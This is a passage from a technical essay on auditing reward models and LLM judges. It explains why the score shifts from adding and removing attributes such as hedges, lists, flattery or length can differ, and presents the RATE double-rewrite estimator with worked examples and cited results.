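Effects do not always vary detectably, though. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) studied how a prompt's politeness affects the length of a chatbot's reply. They had GPT-4-Turbo make polite prompts impolite and impolite ones polite, and kept 15,961 pairs. Polite prompts produced replies about 14 tokens shorter, and the effect did not differ significantly between kinds of task. This is weak evidence of a constant effect because the estimates were imprecise.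 The estimated reduction was about 1.5 tokens for editing tasks and 21 for text generation, with standard errors of 10 to 13 tokens on the differences between tasks. They also measured reply length, not reward scores. Finally, they averaged the two directions of rewriting together, and because only 20.8% of the original prompts were polite, the average mostly reflects the effect of adding politeness.

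### Results reported by direction

Reber and colleagues estimated the ATT and ATU separately for several reward models and attributes. They cite helpfulness in the HelpSteer dataset as an example where the two differ substantially. These were double-rewrite estimates, so polish common to both rewrites should cancel. This is the closest published evidence for a real difference between the two sets of responses, but it is not conclusive because other rewriting errors, such as incomplete removal of the attribute, could still affect the two estimates unequally.

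Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, also report results by direction, but their directions are "worse" and "better" rather than "remove" and "add". They took pairs of responses to the same prompt and had GPT-4o make the preferred response worse and the rejected one better, along 15 attributes such as clarity, harmlessness and assertiveness. They counted how often each change reversed the reward model's preference.

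For three reward models and three datasets, Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by these reversal rates, once for each direction. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.49, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The attributes that mattered most when GPT-4o worsened a preferred response were therefore largely different from those that mattered most when it improved a rejected one.

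That is consistent with the idea that an attribute's effect depends on the response it starts from. Topic cannot be the reason, because both responses answered the same prompt. But the starting response and the direction of the edit changed together, so the rankings do not show which was responsible. The results also cannot give an ATT or ATU, because Jiang and colleagues grouped responses by which one the reward model preferred, not by whether they had the attribute, and counted reversals instead of averaging score shifts.

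### Making the two sets alike

If differences between the source responses cause the gap, making the two sets alike should close it. *Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence* (2017) states that when treated and untreated units are comparable within each cell, the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the average of the cell effects, with each cell weighted by the share of all treated units that fall in it. An auditor can therefore estimate the effect in each cell from additions, then average these effects using each cell's share of the removal set as its weight.

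In practice, each response that lacks the attribute receives a weight of $p(w)/[1-p(w)]$. For the list example, that is 80/20 = 4 for a how-to response and 10/90 = 1/9 for a factual one. The 20 how-to responses without lists now count as 80, and the 90 factual ones count as 10, which is exactly the mix among responses with lists. The weighted add shift is

$$\frac{80(1.0)+10(0.1)}{90} = +0.90,$$

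which cancels the removal shift of −0.90.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because a few responses carry most of the weight. The auditor rewrote 110 responses, but the effective sample size is about 25 by a standard measure (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights).

Matching serves the same purpose by pairing each response that has a list with a similar one that doesn't. In the example, the auditor would have to use each of the 20 how-to responses without lists four times. It would be better to sample many responses to each prompt from the same language model, then compare those that happen to have lists with those that don't. This would hold the prompt, topic and writer constant. Sampling this way doesn't help if every response to a prompt has a list, because there is nothing to match and the weight $p(w)/[1-p(w)]$ has a denominator of zero.

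Neither method accounts for differences the auditor has not measured. For example, a language model answering the same how-to prompt several times might use a list only when its answer has distinct steps, which is also when a list is most useful. Farahat's cells had a similar problem. Where remote work was rarest, 10% of remote postings were for senior jobs, compared with 4% of on-site ones. Comparing only jobs with the same industry, experience level and work type reduced the difference in log pay there from 0.42 to 0.24. In the job displacement data, unobserved differences made effects vary by about as much as the average effects. A gap that remains after reweighting by prompt type could therefore still come from differences between the source responses.

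#### Responses in the wrong set

The auditor also has to sort the responses correctly by whether they have the attribute, often using a language model to label them. In Farahat's data, the labelling model missed 55% of remote jobs, and the jobs it missed paid more than those it caught. It tended to miss jobs whose long postings mentioned remote work only once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. A model labelling hedges could likewise miss a single "perhaps" in a long answer.

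Such errors can create a gap even when the attribute has the same effect $\tau$ everywhere. Let $f_0$ be the share of responses labelled as lacking the attribute that actually have it, and $f_1$ the share labelled as having it that actually lack it. If a perfect rewriter leaves these mislabelled responses unchanged, the add shift is $(1-f_0)\tau$, the removal shift is $-(1-f_1)\tau$, and

$$G = (f_1 - f_0)\,\tau.$$

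Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses contain flattery, and the labelling model flags 30 responses, 15 with flattery and 15 without. Half of the removal set has nothing to remove, while only 5 of the 970 responses in the addition set already contain flattery. If flattery raises every score by 1.0, adding it shifts the average score by +0.99 and removing it shifts the average by −0.50. Farahat notes that false positives do the most damage when the treatment is rare, because the flagged group is small and the pool of untreated responses that can be wrongly flagged is very large. An auditor should therefore check a sample from both sets by hand before interpreting a gap between the two shifts.

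### The rewriter bonus also depends on the source

A serious objection to this explanation is that the source responses affect the rewriter bonus as well as the attribute's effect. If forum posts need more tidying than answers written by a language model, and also contain fewer lists, the gap will depend on the mix of sources even if a list changes the score by the same amount in every response.

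Suppose a list always raises the score by 0.3. Suppose also that the rewriting itself adds 0.6 to the score of a forum answer, whether the edit adds or removes a list, and adds nothing to the score of an answer written by a language model.

| Source | With a list | Without a list | Add shift | Removal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answers | 10 | 90 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Model-written answers | 80 | 20 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

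The overall add shift is +0.79 and the removal shift is −0.23, for a gap of +0.56. An auditor who ran only additions would conclude that the effect of a list is three times as large in forum answers. Reweighting the additions to match the removal set would reduce the add shift to +0.37 and the gap to +0.13. This reduction would seem to confirm that the effect of a list varies by source, even though only the bonus varies.

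Reber and colleagues' experiments show that this can happen. One example is the film reviews with typos. They also found a weaker version of the same result without adding typos, when they used a sentiment classifier as a reward model and estimated the effect of a review's length, which should be close to zero. As they increased the share of long reviews from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and reduced it to zero among negative ones, the single-rewrite estimate became steadily more negative, though it remained small. The double-rewrite estimate did not change.

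Alavi and colleagues saw the same dependence on the source in their prompts. They inspected 100 pairs in which the rewrite had changed the length by more than five tokens, and found that most of the excess came from GPT-4-Turbo correcting grammatical errors in the originals while changing the politeness. They excluded such pairs from their main analysis, but including them gave consistent results.

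In a baseline test, Jiang and colleagues found a large difference between directions even though the alterations targeted no attribute. They asked GPT-4o for 15 random alterations of each response in HelpSteer2, a later version of HelpSteer. At least one alteration of the preferred response scored below the rejected response in 86% of pairs, while at least one alteration of the rejected response scored above the preferred response in only 5%. Random changes presumably damage a text more often than they improve it. An auditor targeting an attribute could mistake this effect for a difference in how much the attribute matters to good and bad responses.

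The two causes can still be told apart despite this objection, because they leave different patterns within cells. If the attribute has the same average effect on a cell's responses with and without it, its contributions to the two shifts cancel, and any remaining gap is the sum of the two bonuses. In the first list example, the shifts cancel for how-to prompts (+1.0 and −1.0) and for factual prompts (+0.1 and −0.1). In the second example, they cancel for model-written answers but add up to +1.2 for forum answers. An auditor should therefore calculate the gap separately for each kind of source before pooling or reweighting. A gap of zero within a cell doesn't prove that the rewriter added no bonus, since a positive bonus in one direction could offset a negative one in the other. A nonzero gap could also come from the source responses, because those in the same cell may contain different amounts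 of the attribute.

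## Third explanation: the reward model responds nonlinearly

A hedged response may contain one "perhaps" or five. An audit that labels both as hedged treats removing one hedge and removing five as the same edit. The score shifts from adding and removing hedges can then differ in size even if the rewriter makes no unwanted changes and the two sets of responses match in topic and quality.

"Nonlinear" can mean three things here. The score may respond unevenly to the amount of the attribute, so that the first hedge lowers the score more than the third does. The effect of a hedge may depend on what else the prompt or response contains, which is called an interaction. Or the score may depend on a reference point, so that a loss counts for more than an equal gain, as it often does for people. In a model that scores one response at a time, the first two can contribute to the gap between adding and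 removing an attribute, but a reference point can do so only if the model's input supplies one.

### A curve needs different endpoints

As an invented example, suppose that otherwise identical responses with 0, 1, 2 and 3 hedges score 0, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9. Adding one hedge to an unhedged response lowers the score by 0.6. If the naturally hedged responses contain three hedges each, removing all three raises the score by 0.9, and the gap is +0.3. If the rewriter leaves one hedge behind, the score rises by only 0.3, and the gap is −0.3. An auditor would conclude that removing hedges matters 1.5 times as much as adding them in the first case, and half as much in the second.

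The table compares several removals with the same addition, from 0 hedges to 1. The last column gives the gap for a reward model that responds linearly, where each hedge lowers the score by 0.6.

| Removal | Shift from removal | Gap | Gap with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hedge to 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 hedges to 0 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| 3 hedges to 1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| 3 hedges to 2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |

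Only in the bottom row does the curve alone cause the gap, because both edits change one hedge but at different points on the scale. If the removal exactly reverses the addition, the gap is zero however sharply the curve bends. If the two edits change different numbers of hedges, there is a gap even when the curve is replaced by a straight line.

Let $f(d)$ be the score of a response with $d$ hedges. If every addition starts from zero hedges and every removal ends there, $f(0)$ cancels from the sum of the shifts, leaving

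$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[f(D_{\text{added}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(D_{\text{natural}})\big],$$

where $D_{\text{added}}$ is the number of hedges the rewriter puts in and $D_{\text{natural}}$ is the number that naturally hedged responses contain. A rewriter that added one, two or three hedges as often as they naturally occur would produce no gap, whatever the shape of $f$.

Dividing each shift by the number of hedges changed corrects for unequal numbers of hedges only if the score changes linearly with that number. In the example, adding one hedge lowers the score by 0.6, while removing three raises it by 0.9, or 0.3 per hedge. Removal therefore looks more important when we compare totals, even though addition looks twice as important per hedge.

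The curve also makes incomplete removal more serious. If an edit removes two of three hedges, the remaining one still carries two thirds of the original penalty (0.6 of 0.9). A threshold would have the opposite effect. If one or two flattering phrases don't change the score and a third lowers it by 0.9, then adding one phrase to a plain response has no effect, removing one from a response with three raises the score by 0.9, and leaving one or two behind does no harm.

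Whether such a gap counts as rewriter error depends on how many hedges the auditor wanted added. If the auditor wanted one, the rewriter made the intended change, and the gap of +0.3 is the difference between an ATU of −0.6 and an ATT of −0.9. If the auditor wanted the usual three, both averages are −0.9 and the rewriter added too few, which gives the additions a bonus of +0.3. The definitions of ATT and ATU assume that each response has a single hedged version, so an auditor has to specify the number of hedges before either average has a clear meaning.

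Some curvature comes from the scale on which auditors report results. Suppose a hedge always lowers the score by exactly 1 point, and the auditor converts scores into the Bradley–Terry probability of beating a fixed competitor that scores 0. Hedging a response that scores 0 lowers its probability from 50% to 27%. Removing a hedge from a response that scores 3 raises its probability only from 95% to 98%. The probability changes differ this much, even though both raw scores move by 1 point, because the probability curve flattens near 100%. Win rates and reversal counts can mislead in a similar way.

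### Evidence from length

Researchers have studied length more closely than any other attribute whose amount can vary. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, then trained a small model to predict their scores from length alone. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases fell slightly.

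If this curve described the effect of length itself, lengthening a response from 50 to 100 tokens would raise the score, while shortening one from 250 to 200 would barely change it, so the gap would be positive. But the evidence is correlational, because the curve is fitted to different responses, not to longer and shorter versions of the same one. Very short responses may score badly because they leave out something the user needed. The fitting procedure also maximises only the correlation between predicted and actual scores, so it recovers the shape of the relation but not how much the score changes per token.

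Zhao and colleagues also used the fitted curve to correct the reward models. The uncorrected Qwen-based model agreed with the human choice in 80.7% of pairs where people had chosen the longer response, but in only 56.9% of pairs where they had chosen the shorter, a difference of 24 points. Two existing corrections that assume a straight line reduced the difference to 21 and 19 points, while the correction based on the curve reduced it to 8. With Gemma, the straight-line corrections reduced the difference from 33 points to 28 and 20, and the curve-based correction reduced it to 3. These results are consistent with a curved relation, though the methods also differ in other ways.

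Fein and colleagues changed length directly by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite correct solutions to school maths problems into verbose versions, which raised the average length from 171 words to 477. They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one. The table also gives two correlations between length and score from the same paper. One is across all responses in RewardBench 2. The other is among 64 responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts from the AlpacaEval dataset.

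| Reward model | Accuracy, concise solution | Accuracy, verbose solution | Correlation, all responses | Correlation, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 |

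DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favours length on every measure. For the other four, longer responses score higher across RewardBench 2, yet making a correct solution longer reduces its chance of beating an incorrect one. A curve of score against length, fitted across different responses, can therefore slope upwards even where adding words to a given response lowers its score.

The two results could both be right if scores rise with length up to some point and then fall, or if the longer responses in RewardBench 2 are better. The maths experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it tested only two lengths, and detecting a rise and then a fall takes at least three. Its accuracies also measure only how often the correct solution scored higher, not by how many points.

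*Judging the Judges* (2026) compares language model judges on two kinds of response pairs. In one, the longer response elaborates on the shorter without adding facts. In the other, the shorter response is a truncated version of a complete one. The Claude judge slightly disfavoured elaboration (−0.12, where a positive number means a preference for length) but chose the complete response over the truncated one 96% of the time. Three other judges favoured elaboration, by 0.24 to 0.44, and also chose the complete response 88% to 100% of the time. If a reward model behaved like the Claude judge, both lengthening and shortening a complete response would lower its score, and the gap would be negative. But truncation removes content as well as words, so these results do not show how scores vary with length alone.

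### Few experiments vary the amount

No published audit appears to have scored the same responses with one, two and three hedges, or with increasing numbers of list items or flattering phrases. Fein and colleagues compared one fixed hedging prefix with none, which gives two points on the curve.

Numerical confidence ratings would be a natural way to measure the response at more points. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) appended confidence scores to responses and found that reward models systematically favoured high ones, but it compared a high range with a low one rather than testing each number. When Fein and colleagues adapted this test, they replaced the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high" because some models favoured particular numbers on the scale, which suggests that the response is irregular rather than smooth. They recorded which word scored highest for each correct answer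 but did not report each word's average score, so their results don't give a curve either.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) varies how much is removed, but it removes evidence rather than style. Language model judges scored whether two database records described the same thing, with 30% or 50% of the evidence hidden. On one dataset, hiding 30% lowered GPT-4o-mini's mean score by 0.439 points, and hiding 50% lowered it by 0.691. The second drop would have been 0.73 if each piece of evidence counted equally, so the response was close to linear. With a differently worded prompt, the drops were 0.174 and 0.228. The second would have been 0.29 under a linear response, so this response was more clearly nonlinear. The prompt can apparently change the shape of the response as well as its size.

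Dose is hard to measure. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) uses responses to 25 prompts, written at seven levels of sycophancy. A language model rated the overt flattery in each response from 0 to 4. From the lowest level to the highest, the average flattery ratings were 0, 0, 0.08, 1.20, 4, 4 and 4. An auditor who plotted reward against the seven levels might see a plateau across the top three even if reward fell steadily as flattery increased, because most of the measured increase in flattery occurs between the fourth and fifth levels. The rating scale also stops at 4, so it may hide differences among the top three levels.

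*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids the problem of counting phrases by changing a reward model's internal activations directly. The software estimates a direction in the activations for a concept such as hedging or agreement, adds increasing multiples of it, and records the score. The amount added is exact, but it is an amount of activation, not of text. If the score changed in a straight line with that amount, this would not show that a third hedge lowers the score as much as the first, because the third hedge might move the activations less. The last step in these models is also a weighted sum of activations, so adding a direction immediately before that step produces a straight line however the model responds to the wording.

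The same caution applies to Fein and colleagues' classification of biases. They call length and hedging biases "low-complexity" because removing a single direction from the activations largely corrects them, and sycophancy "high-complexity" because such a removal doesn't largely correct it. The classification describes how the model represents an attribute, not whether each additional hedge lowers the score by the same amount.

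### When the effect depends on the rest of the text

When an attribute interacts with the rest of the text, the same amount of it can have different effects. Fein and colleagues compared correct answers with copies that began with the same hedging prefix, and grouped the questions by whether the reward model ranked the correct answer above an incorrect one. On PlausibleQA, a question-answering dataset, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the unhedged copy 84.6% of the time when its ranking was right, but only 23.5% of the time when its ranking was wrong. On maths questions, the same model preferred the unhedged copy more than 99% of the time in both groups. The interaction therefore varies by dataset, although the size of the penalty on maths questions could still differ between the groups without showing up in percentages this close to 100.

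Their sycophancy test shows an interaction with the prompt. They kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models chose it between 23.7% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63.3% (DeBERTa) of the time. The suggestion changed the answers' relative scores even though the answers themselves were the same. When the user suggested the right answer, the models chose it between 60.2% and 99.6% of the time. The test counts choices and does not vary how strongly a response agrees or flatters, so it provides no evidence about a dose curve.

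To see how interaction leads to a gap, let $C = 1$ if an answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and suppose the attribute changes the score by $\beta + \delta C$. With a perfect rewriter,

$$G = \text{ATU} - \text{ATT} = \delta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid W=0] - \mathbb{E}[C \mid W=1]\Big).$$

Suppose a hedge lowers the score by 1.0 in a correct answer and by 0.2 in an incorrect one, so that $\delta = -0.8$. If 80% of unhedged answers and 40% of hedged answers are correct, the gap is −0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32. Matching the two sets so that they contain equal shares of correct answers would remove this gap, so interaction is a case of the second explanation. Matching would not remove a gap caused by adding one hedge and deleting three.

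The attribute's effect on the score can also depend on other features that the rewriter changes. If hedges lower the score more in polished prose, then polishing a response changes the effect the auditor is trying to measure. The double rewrite therefore relies on the assumption that there is no such interaction.

### The analogy with loss aversion

Reber and colleagues cite human preferences as a reason to expect asymmetry in reward models. The underlying theory is prospect theory. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) summarizes it as saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, become less sensitive to changes farther from that point, and respond more strongly to losses than to gains. The strength of this last effect, loss aversion, is usually written as $\lambda$. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026)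 cites human estimates of about 2.25 and 1.96. If $\lambda$ is 2.25, losing $100 weighs as much as gaining $225.

If an attribute's effect had size $t$ as a gain and $\lambda t$ as a loss, the gap would be $(1-\lambda)t$. This is negative whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 1, whether the attribute raises or lowers the score, because either adding or removing it must produce the loss. With $t = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 2.25$, the shifts would be 0.4 and −0.9.

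For a fixed prompt and pair of texts, a model that scores one response at a time cannot behave this way. It can show something like diminishing sensitivity, as in the hedge example, where each added hedge lowers the score by less than the one before. Even if the people whose choices trained it were loss-averse, the model could reflect this only in the fixed score it gives each finished response.

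Some training methods do build in a reference point. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* describes a family of methods that weight gains and losses differently. They measure a response's implied reward by how much more likely the response is under the model being trained than under a reference model. But this reference is another model, and once training ends, a given response to a given prompt has only one implied reward, so the same limit applies.

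The prompt can supply a reference point. If a user pastes in a draft and asks for a revision, the reward model's input includes both the draft and the revised text, and the model could penalise the loss of a list more than it rewards the gain of one. An ordinary audit would not detect this, because it keeps the prompt the same. An auditor would have to change the prompt with the direction of the edit, pasting in the version with the list to test removal and the version without it to test addition.

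*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* reports a related effect of the prompt. When ten reward models scored single-token answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the scores differed more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. With a negatively framed prompt, they differed more sharply among negative words. This resembles framing effects in people, but the comparison is between different words rather than between adding and removing the same word, and the result under the positive prompt is the opposite of what loss aversion would suggest.

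#### Bad cues that cost more than good cues gain

The most extensive evidence that looks like loss aversion comes from judges that see one answer at a time. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models score answers from 1 to 10, with and without cues meant to be irrelevant to quality. A favourable cue might be a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful, and an unfavourable one a note that 87% found it unhelpful. Unfavourable cues lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 0.85 on average, while favourable cues raised them by 0.24. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.36 and 0.02. The averages for favourable cues exclude two kinds that lowered scores, so they understate the asymmetry. The pattern remained when stricter instructions lowered the average score from about 8.5 to about 5.5, so a ceiling on the scale does not explain it.

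The pattern is better understood as a curve with a neutral answer in the middle and a steeper slope on the negative side. The favourable and unfavourable notes are different texts, and deleting either one would exactly reverse the score change from adding it. The pattern is therefore not loss aversion in the sense that matters for an audit.

Such a curve can still cause a gap if the rewriter "removes" a favourable cue by replacing it with an unfavourable one. Llama-3.1-8B's averages imply a shift of about +0.24 for adding a favourable cue to a neutral answer, and about −1.10 for replacing that cue with an unfavourable one.

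Language models' own decisions also give little reason to expect human-like loss aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimates of $\lambda$ from models' monetary choices ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found some models more sensitive to losses and others more sensitive to gains, and prospect theory did not describe every model's choices. Choosing between gambles is a different task from scoring text, so this is only weak evidence about reward models.

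### Judges that see both responses

A judge that receives the original and the rewrite together can compare them, so it could in principle be loss-averse. It may also favour a response because of its position. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) cites findings that reordering the options can flip a judge's preference.

Suppose a judge's score measures how much better the second response is than the first, with a constant bias $p$ towards the first. If the auditor always shows the original first and the attribute's true effect is $\tau$, the add shift is $\tau - p$, the removal shift is $-\tau - p$, and the gap is $-2p$. For a hedge with $\tau = -0.6$ and a bias of $p = 0.2$, the shifts are −0.8 and +0.4. Hedging then seems to matter twice as much when the rewriter adds it as when the rewriter removes it, which looks like loss aversion. Showing every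 pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias.

Unfortunately, balancing the order in this way also makes it impossible to detect loss aversion. Write $m(a,b)$ for the judge's report when it sees $a$ first and $b$ second. The balanced shift from $y_0$ to $y_1$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[m(y_0,y_1) - m(y_1,y_0)\big],$$

and exchanging the two texts reverses its sign exactly. The judge needs to know which response came first in time, and position no longer provides that information. An auditor testing for loss aversion should therefore label one response as the original and the other as the revision, give each text each label equally often, and show both orders under each labelling.

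The labels can also introduce bias. When Xu and colleagues appended a sentence stating that an answer had been carefully revised, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose by 0.41 to 1.15 points, depending on the benchmark. A preference for anything labelled a revision would raise scores whether the attribute was added or removed, which would increase the gap. Loss aversion would decrease it, so the two effects could cancel. The auditor can estimate the label's effect separately by giving the judge two identical texts, one labelled as the original and the other as the revision.

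Scoring each response on its own avoids the problem of presentation order. Fein and colleagues did this when they used GPT-5.1 to rate how much uncertainty responses expressed. But order can still matter if the prompt itself lists options. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 percentage points depending on whether the prompt listed the correct answer first or last. An auditor should therefore use exactly the same prompt to score the original and the rewrite.

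## Rewriting twice to separate rewriter error from attribute effect

Auditors cannot measure the rewriter bonus directly, but Reber and colleagues found a way to cancel it. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), has the rewriter edit each response twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. If GPT-4o tidies a response while removing its hedges, the version with the hedges put back should be tidy too. RATE therefore compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score.

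### The procedure

RATE starts from prompts and responses, with a label on each response for whether it has the attribute. If labels are missing, a classifier can supply them. The rewriter puts each response into the opposite state. In the length experiments, for example, Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. The rewriter then receives its own output with the reverse instruction. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the auditor subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it. Averaging these differences gives

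$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\Big[R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big],$$

$$\widehat{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\Big[R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big],$$

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATT}} + \frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATU}},$$

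where $n_1$ responses have the attribute and $n_0$ lack it. In the ATT formula, the version with the attribute is the second rewrite. In the ATU formula, it is the first. This makes no difference if both rewrites are equally polished, but it matters a great deal if they are not.

In the earlier example, the attribute raises every score by 1.0 and the rewriter's polish adds 0.5. The second rewrite adds no more polish because the first has already brought the text up to the rewriter's usual standard.

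| Original response | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the attribute | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Has the attribute | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Only the double rewrite gives the correct effect in both rows.

The extra rewrite is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o produce both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews.

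### Two assumptions and a proof

To show when the method works, Reber and colleagues treat a response as a function $Y(W,Z,\xi)$, where $W$ is the attribute, $Z$ stands for features that rewriting does not change, such as topic and language, and $\xi$ stands for features that rewriting may change, such as grammar and punctuation.

They assume that the score is a sum of two parts:

$$R\big(X,Y(W,Z,\xi)\big) = R_{W,Z}(X,W,Z) + R_\xi(X,\xi).$$

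This allows the attribute's effect to depend on $Z$ but not on $\xi$. A list can raise the score more in a how-to answer than in a factual one, but it has to raise the score by the same amount in tidy and untidy prose.

They also assume that every rewrite replaces $\xi$ with a random draw from one fixed distribution. That distribution depends on the rewriter, but not on the original's wording, whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute, or whether the rewrite is the first or the second. Their notation also presupposes that each rewrite ends up with or without the attribute, as instructed.

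Under these conditions, Reber and colleagues prove that the RATE estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased (correct on average) and consistent (they approach the true value as the number of responses grows). For a response that has the attribute, the two rewrites score

$$R_{W,Z}(x,0,z) + R_\xi(x,\tilde\xi) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) + R_\xi(x,\tilde{\tilde\xi}),$$

where $\tilde\xi$ and $\tilde{\tilde\xi}$ are the incidental features of the first and second rewrites. Both come from the same distribution, so their contributions have the same mean and cancel when the auditor subtracts the first score from the second. The expected difference is

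$$R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,z).$$

The two ideal versions of the original response also differ in score by exactly this amount. They share the original's $\xi$, so its contribution cancels too. Averaging over all responses that have the attribute therefore gives the ATT, and the same argument with the order reversed gives the ATU. Both estimates are consistent by the law of large numbers. The result for the ATE follows because the weights $n_1/(n_0+n_1)$ and $n_0/(n_0+n_1)$ approach the true shares of responses with and without the attribute.

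Reber and colleagues call these conditions sufficient but not necessary, so RATE can work even if they fail. For example, the proof treats $\tilde\xi$ and $\tilde{\tilde\xi}$ as independent draws, but the cancellation needs only equal means. In one of their samples, GPT-4o had to change the opening of a film review full of typos. It corrected the first sentence but left "aMny ealry reviewers" and the other misspellings, so it clearly didn't draw a fresh set of incidental features. But the same misspellings appear in both rewrites, so they cancel in the comparison. Shared errors even make the estimate more precise, because the difference between two scores varies less when they rise and fall together.

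A failure of additivity is more serious. Suppose a hedge lowers the score by 1.0 in polished prose and by 0.6 in rough prose. Suppose also that the hedged responses are rough forum posts and the unhedged ones are polished answers from a language model. The ATT is then −0.6 and the ATU is −1.0. If the rewriter polishes everything, RATE will give −1.0 for both and hide a real difference between the two groups, because it measures the effect of hedging in the rewriter's prose rather than in the original prose.

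### An exact split of the gap

The score of the original plays no part in RATE, but it is still useful for explaining the add-remove gap. Subtracting it from the score of the second rewrite gives the round-trip residual. The means of this residual for the two groups are

$$\rho_0 = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(Y,1),0)) - R(X,Y) \mid W=0\big],$$

$$\rho_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(Y,0),1)) - R(X,Y) \mid W=1\big].$$

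Write $\text{ATU}_2$ and $\text{ATT}_2$ for the expected values of the double-rewrite estimates. Adding and subtracting the score of the second rewrite inside each shift gives

$$S_{\text{add}} = \text{ATU}_2 + \rho_0, \qquad S_{\text{remove}} = -\text{ATT}_2 + \rho_1,$$

and therefore

$$G = (\text{ATU}_2 - \text{ATT}_2) + \rho_0 + \rho_1.$$

Reber and colleagues do not give this identity, but it follows from arithmetic alone, with no assumption about the rewriter or the reward model. It also holds exactly for sample averages if the auditor uses the same responses and the same first rewrites throughout. In the table's example, both double-rewrite estimates are 1.0 and both residuals are 0.5, which gives the gap of +1.0.

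The earlier identity, $G = (\text{ATU} - \text{ATT}) + b_{\text{add}} + b_{\text{remove}}$, has the same form but contains only quantities that nobody can observe. Comparing the two shows how far each double-rewrite estimate is from the truth:

$$\text{ATU}_2 - \text{ATU} = b_{\text{add}} - \rho_0, \qquad \text{ATT}_2 - \text{ATT} = \rho_1 - b_{\text{remove}}.$$

Each bias is a difference between the errors of two rewrites. The bonuses $b_{\text{add}}$ and $b_{\text{remove}}$ are the errors of the first rewrites, and the residuals are the errors of the second rewrites. An auditor can measure the residuals because the target of the second rewrite, the original text, already exists. Under RATE's assumptions, the two errors are equal on average within each group, so the residual estimates the bonus.

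Rewriting twice started as a check of this kind. Reber and colleagues credit Nikolaos Ignatiadis with suggesting it to test whether rewrites are perfect counterfactuals. A perfect rewriter would return every original unchanged after two rewrites, so every residual would be zero.

A nonzero residual can also come from the amount of the attribute. In the earlier example of a curved relationship between hedging and score, responses with 0, 1 and 3 hedges scored 0, −0.6 and −0.9. If the rewriter always adds one hedge, rewriting a three-hedge response twice removes all three hedges and then adds one back. The residual is −0.6 + 0.9 = +0.3, although the rewriter changed nothing except the hedging. Both double-rewrite estimates are −0.6 because both measure the effect of a single hedge, so the residual accounts for the whole gap of +0.3. An auditor could avoid mistaking this residual for an effect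 of polish by counting the hedges in the original and the twice-rewritten response.

An audit that rewrites each response only once, like that of He and colleagues, cannot supply any of these terms.

### When errors depend only on direction

RATE's second assumption rules out a rewriter that makes different errors when adding an attribute than when removing it. But such errors don't necessarily distort the comparison between the ATT and the ATU. This result and the one on drift below are not in the paper; they come from putting particular errors into the two bias formulas.

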